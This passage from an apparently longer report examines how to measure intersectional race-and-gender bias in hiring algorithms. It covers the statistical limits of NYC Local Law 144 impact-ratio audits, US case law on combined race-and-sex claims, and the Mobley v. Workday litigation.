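These results are weak evidence about language models. The games involve no names or résumés, so a stereotype attached to a name like Latisha could not affect the score. Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model it built. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, often because the employer did not let pymetrics ask.

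The dataset does show why an interaction between race and gender could matter more in a vendor's software than in a single recruiter's judgment. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% all ten times, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' field experiment, rejections by different employers were consistent with independent decisions. If a vendor's models shared a penalty specific to Black women or Black men, applicants in that group would face it at each employer that used them.

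### Why real applicants cannot replace a name audit

Differences in which jobs people apply for can create a contrast even if a tool treats everyone alike. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of applicants for one job and 30% for another, whatever their race or gender. White men, White women and Black men apply equally often to both jobs, so the tool recommends 50% of each group. If 70% of Black women apply for the more selective job, the tool recommends only 42% of them. The combined contrast is −8 points, although there is no race gap in either job.

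Analyzing each job separately solves that problem but doesn't account for differences in qualifications. If the Black women who apply for a job have more experience than the other applicants, a tool could penalize them and still recommend all four groups at the same rate. Researchers can adjust for the qualifications they observe but may miss others. A name audit avoids this by keeping qualifications identical.

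Bommasani and colleagues took a step toward such a design by having pymetrics run 939 past applicants through each of 495 models. This removes differences in where people applied but not in how they played the games. The sample is too small to measure an interaction. If it resembled applicants as a whole, only about 34 of the 939 would have reported being Black. Running the same simulation on a much larger sample could measure the interaction for each model.

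### What Local Law 144 measures

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate impact ratios, which the auditor must report by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two.

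Suppose the groups are equal in size and a tool selects 60% of White men, 50% of White women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women.

| Comparison | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White applicants | 45% and 55% | 0.82 |
| Women and men | 45% and 55% | 0.82 |
| Black women and White men | 40% and 60% | 0.67 |

The tool meets a four-fifths threshold for race and for gender separately, but Black women fall well below it in the combined table. Even so, the race gap is 10 points among both women and men, so the interaction contrast is zero.

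The threshold can also miss an interaction. If a tool selects 50% of White men, White women and Black men but 41% of Black women, every ratio is at least 0.82. The contrast is −9 points, and all of it is an extra penalty on Black women. Impact ratios for combined groups are useful for finding a badly disadvantaged group but are a poor test of whether its disadvantage exceeds the sum of the separate race and gender disadvantages.

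Readers can use the audit summaries to test for an interaction between race and gender, because employers must publish the selection rate and number of applicants for each group. In an example in the city's rule, the rates are 52.2% for White men, 51.2% for White women, 42.0% for Black men and 45.7% for Black women. The rate for Black women is 4.7 points higher than it would be if the race and gender differences simply added together, but with 1,187 applicants in the four groups, the standard error of that estimate is about 6.2 points. An employer with that many applicants could not distinguish a substantial interaction from chance.

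Small groups also distort the ratios. The rule does not require a significance test, and it compares every group with the group that has the highest rate. Suppose a neutral tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and each of the 14 combined groups in the city's table had 100 applicants. Chance alone would put the highest rate near 58.5% and the lowest near 41.5%, on average, so the lowest ratio would be about 0.71.

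For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, although employers often shortlist far fewer than half. In the earlier example of bell-curve scores, the means ranged from 70 for White men to 64 for Black women. Black women's rate in that example is 62% of White men's at the median but 35% at a cut-off of 80. A comparison at the median would also miss an interaction that appears only at a strict cut-off.

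### Small groups, missing data and pooling

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, criticize this rule because it removes small and combined groups from the comparison. Splitting each racial group by sex makes more categories small enough to leave out. In the city's example, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants are 4.6% of the total, but the women among them are only 1.2%, so an auditor could drop their ratio. An auditor could also drop the only combined ratio below 0.8 in that example, which is 0.789 for Native American and Alaska Native women, because they are only 17 of about 2,600 applicants. A ratio based on 17 people is very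 unreliable, but leaving it out does not protect the group. Combining several years of data would be better.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, none from sex alone. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not by itself stop an employer from using the tool.

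Most audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter. Under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic makeup as the others, the share fell to 28%. For example, if 100 people in a group applied, 50 advanced, and another 50 applicants had no recorded race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. An interaction contrast combines four such rates, so missing data can easily change its sign.

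Some published figures had no clear connection with real hiring. A few auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will produce a contrast near zero whatever the tool does to actual applicants.

The law also allows an auditor to pool data from many jobs and employers, which can hide a problem in one of them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position instead. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, also shows how totals can mislead. Women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant disparity. But at the shortlisting stage, the impact ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

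A single line of an audit summary can look reassuring but give little information about intersectional bias. Standard Chartered, a bank, reports selection rates of 54.0% for women and 54.5% for men across more than 283,000 applicants screened by its tool. Those totals do not separate applicants by race, so only the rows that combine race and gender could show whether the two interact.

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, which applies only when a tool's output outweighs every other criterion or overrides human judgment. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits at only 5% of them, according to *Applied and Filtered*. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the employer may have concluded that its tool is exempt. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in those audits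 were above 0.8. Employers with unfavorable results have reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published ratios may look better than those of tools in general.

The city has done little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI conducts bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

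### Combined claims in court

American courts have moved away from the district court's view in *DeGraffenreid* that a plaintiff could not combine race and sex. One way to combine them is a "sex-plus" claim, which alleges that an employer mistreats women who have some further characteristic. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), where a company refused to hire mothers of preschool children but hired fathers of children that age. In *Jefferies*, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that if the law protects women with young children as a subgroup, it must also protect Black women.

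The sex-plus approach treats sex as the main ground and race as an addition, which is hard to reconcile with Crenshaw's argument that Black women's experience is not a variation on White women's. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., also limited sex-plus claims to one extra characteristic, fearing that plaintiffs would otherwise divide the workforce into ever smaller groups. The Ninth Circuit addressed the combination of race and sex directly in *Lam*, where a law school had turned down an Asian woman for a director's post. The court held that bias against Asian women can exist without bias against Asian men or White women. California's 2024 statute goes further by specifying that the state's civil rights laws protect any combination of listed characteristics.

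None of these decisions or statutes requires a plaintiff to prove that her disadvantage exceeds the sum of separate race and sex effects. *Jefferies* and *Lam* allow her to win even if only people who share both her race and sex are disadvantaged. In a sex-plus case, the usual comparison is between women and men who share the extra characteristic. For Black women, this means measuring the gender gap among Black applicants, without comparing it to the gender gap among other applicants.

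Disparate-impact law also starts from a difference in selection rates. In the example with rates of 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%, recognizing Black women as a group would matter a great deal, because only the combined ratio fails the four-fifths rule. A combined claim is therefore most useful in law where two moderate disadvantages add up, even if there is no extra penalty. However, *Jefferies* and *Lam* each concerned one woman's treatment by one employer, so they leave open how courts will handle statistics on combined groups from screening software. The four-fifths rule is only a guideline, and a ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from every claim.

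### *Mobley v. Workday* and federal enforcement

The leading American case on automated screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley and three other applicants accuse Workday, which sells hiring software, of discriminating through its screening tools. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers who let its software reject or advance candidates. A vendor can therefore face discrimination claims even though its customers make the hires.

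Mobley first brought claims based on race, age and disability, and the plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and violations of California law. In March 2026 the judge let some of the disparate-impact claims proceed (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). HR Dive reports a ruling that job applicants may bring such claims over age. On June 22 the judge allowed the California claims to proceed because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

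The plaintiffs do not need to prove an interaction for any of these claims. Maatman and colleagues list race, sex, age and disability as separate grounds and describe no claim on behalf of Black women as a group. Procedural rules can also keep grounds separate. In the June ruling, the judge dismissed a federal race claim by FaithLinh Rowe, an Asian American woman, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it and their earlier race claims covered only Black applicants. A combined argument may be easier to make under the surviving California claims, since the 2024 statute amended the employment law behind them.

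Private suits like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The order cannot repeal Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, so applicants can still sue, but they have to gather the evidence themselves. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on future policy was still unclear. State laws may partly make up for weaker federal enforcement. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI.
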